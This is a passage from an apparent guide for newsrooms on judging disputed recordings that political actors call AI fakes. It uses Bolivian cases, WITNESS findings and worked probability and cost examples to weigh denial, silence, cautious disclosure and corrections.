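Uncertain findings are useful to anyone who wants to discredit an authentic recording. WITNESS reports that about a third of the cases submitted to the Force involve authentic media that political actors or confused audiences have called AI. Its examples include the Netanyahu café video and the speech that a Ghanaian candidate disowned. Authenticity is harder to prove than manipulation, so an honest expert may be able to say only "we found no sign of AI", while the person denying the recording can simply call it fake.

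A denial from someone with a strong reason to deny is weak evidence. If officials deny 98% of fake recordings that damage them and 90% of real ones, a denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.90, or 1.09. If the port official denied taking the bribe, *p* would rise only from 19.9% to 21.3%. An alibi that a reporter could confirm independently would be much stronger evidence.

Some denials can be maintained after almost any detector result. Cerimedo claimed, in a letter released by his lawyer, that recordings leaked by Bolivia's vice-president, Edmand Lara, combined real conversations with false fragments made by AI. Perfil's *El vicepresidente de Bolivia expone audios de Fernando Cerimedo* adds that he intended to demonstrate the manipulation but admitted that traces of AI might be hard to detect. His claim could be true, because a mixture of real and synthetic speech can mislead a detector.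 But he could cite a flag as proof and dismiss a clearance as a detector error, so an operator should ask for more specific information, such as which sentences are false and what the original conversation contained.

People can also release a fake to discredit authentic evidence before it appears. When Lara played a recording attributed to Cerimedo and the president's wife in August 2026, Cerimedo's former partner, Nadia Beller, said that neither voice was right. She suspected that an obvious fake was being circulated first so that people would later distrust the authentic recordings. Bolpress' *Lara difunde audio atribuido a Cerimedo y Urquidi; Beller cuestiona su autenticidad* (2026) noted that neither her objections nor Lara's opinion of the voices proved whether the recording was authentic. Whether or not it was, operators should judge each new recording on its own evidence, even when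 it comes from the same source.

Politicians may also defer to experts to avoid the question. President Rodrigo Paz said he paid attention to what the courts and expert examination could determine, not to the recordings. That is reasonable if an examination is under way, but according to Perfil, nobody had yet submitted any of Lara's recordings to an independent examination. Reporters can ask who has commissioned one, which file the experts will receive, and when they expect a result.

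### Silence or disclosure

When an item remains uncertain, an operator can say nothing or report it and state the doubt. The Maryland case is a strong argument for silence, because outlets that called the recording unverified still spread the allegation. Gregory notes that people who plant manipulated media usually want journalists to pass it on, and even a cautious report can do that.

Warnings may also do little to reduce a fake's effect. During Hungary's 2026 election campaign, the ruling party posted a video of a girl mourning a father supposedly sent to fight in Ukraine, with a caption admitting it might be AI-generated. WITNESS argues that such content can influence people even when they know it is synthetic. An operator should not assume the word "unverified" will stop readers from believing a convincing clip.

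The argument for disclosure is strongest when a clip has already reached the public. If a vice-president plays a recording at a press conference and careful newsrooms stay silent, people are left with the accounts of politicians who have an interest in it. Silence can also protect somebody powerful from a genuine recording. Noticias' *Escándalo en Bolivia por supuestas grabaciones de Cerimedo con la primera dama* reported the contents of Lara's recording but told readers that they would remain a hypothesis until experts had identified the voices, established the file's origin and ruled out editing.

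The cost rule can also cover the third option, a report that states the doubt. Suppose holding a real clip does 1 unit of harm and publishing a fake as real does 20. The cautious report does 5 units if the clip is fake, because some people will believe it anyway, and 0.4 if it is real, because some will wrongly dismiss it. If the probability *p* that the clip is fake is 19.9%, holding does 0.80 units of harm on average and the cautious report does 1.32, so the editor should hold the clip. But if most of the audience has already seen the clip, the report does less additional harm. If this reduces the 5 to 1, the report's average harm falls to 0.52, and the editor should publish it.

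With the original costs, the cautious report is the best choice when *p* is between 2.6% and 10.7%. The bribery video would run with a warning at 4.3% and without one at 2.4%. These costs are invented, but they show why silence about a doubtful clip can be justified on the day it arrives and disclosure a week later.

The editor can also limit the harm a cautious report might do by describing the dispute without embedding the clip, keeping the allegation out of the headline, and leaving out the name of a private person. The editor has less reason to withhold the name of a minister who has already publicly answered questions about a recording.

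### Correcting the record

Some of these decisions will be wrong even when the operator follows the rule, because a limit of 4.8% still lets some fakes through. After Bolivia Verifica contacted the outlets that shared the old Morales video, several deleted their posts. Deletion stops further sharing from those accounts, but people who have already seen the video may never learn that it was old. A correction should say what the outlet published, what was wrong and how the outlet found out, and it should appear where the original did. A newsroom should publish the same kind of correction if it cast doubt on a recording later shown to be authentic.

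Old findings are easier to use if the organisation keeps each file as well as the verdict on it. In May 2026, Bolivia's government presented recordings attributed to Evo Morales as evidence that he was coordinating protests. His lawyers said a poor AI application had produced them. According to Los Tiempos' *Gobierno acusa a Evo Morales de coordinar movilizaciones* (2026), fact-checkers at ChequeaBolivia recognised one recording as a phone call that had circulated in June 2025, when they had verified it as authentic.

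The government's version was also misleading because it had been edited. Ground News' *Government Presents as Recent an Audio by Evo Morales* summarizes Bolivia Verifica's analysis, which describes cuts and rearranged fragments that changed the context of the conversation. The 2025 verdict was enough to answer the claim that AI had invented the call, but the fact-checkers needed the original recording to find out how the audio had since been edited.
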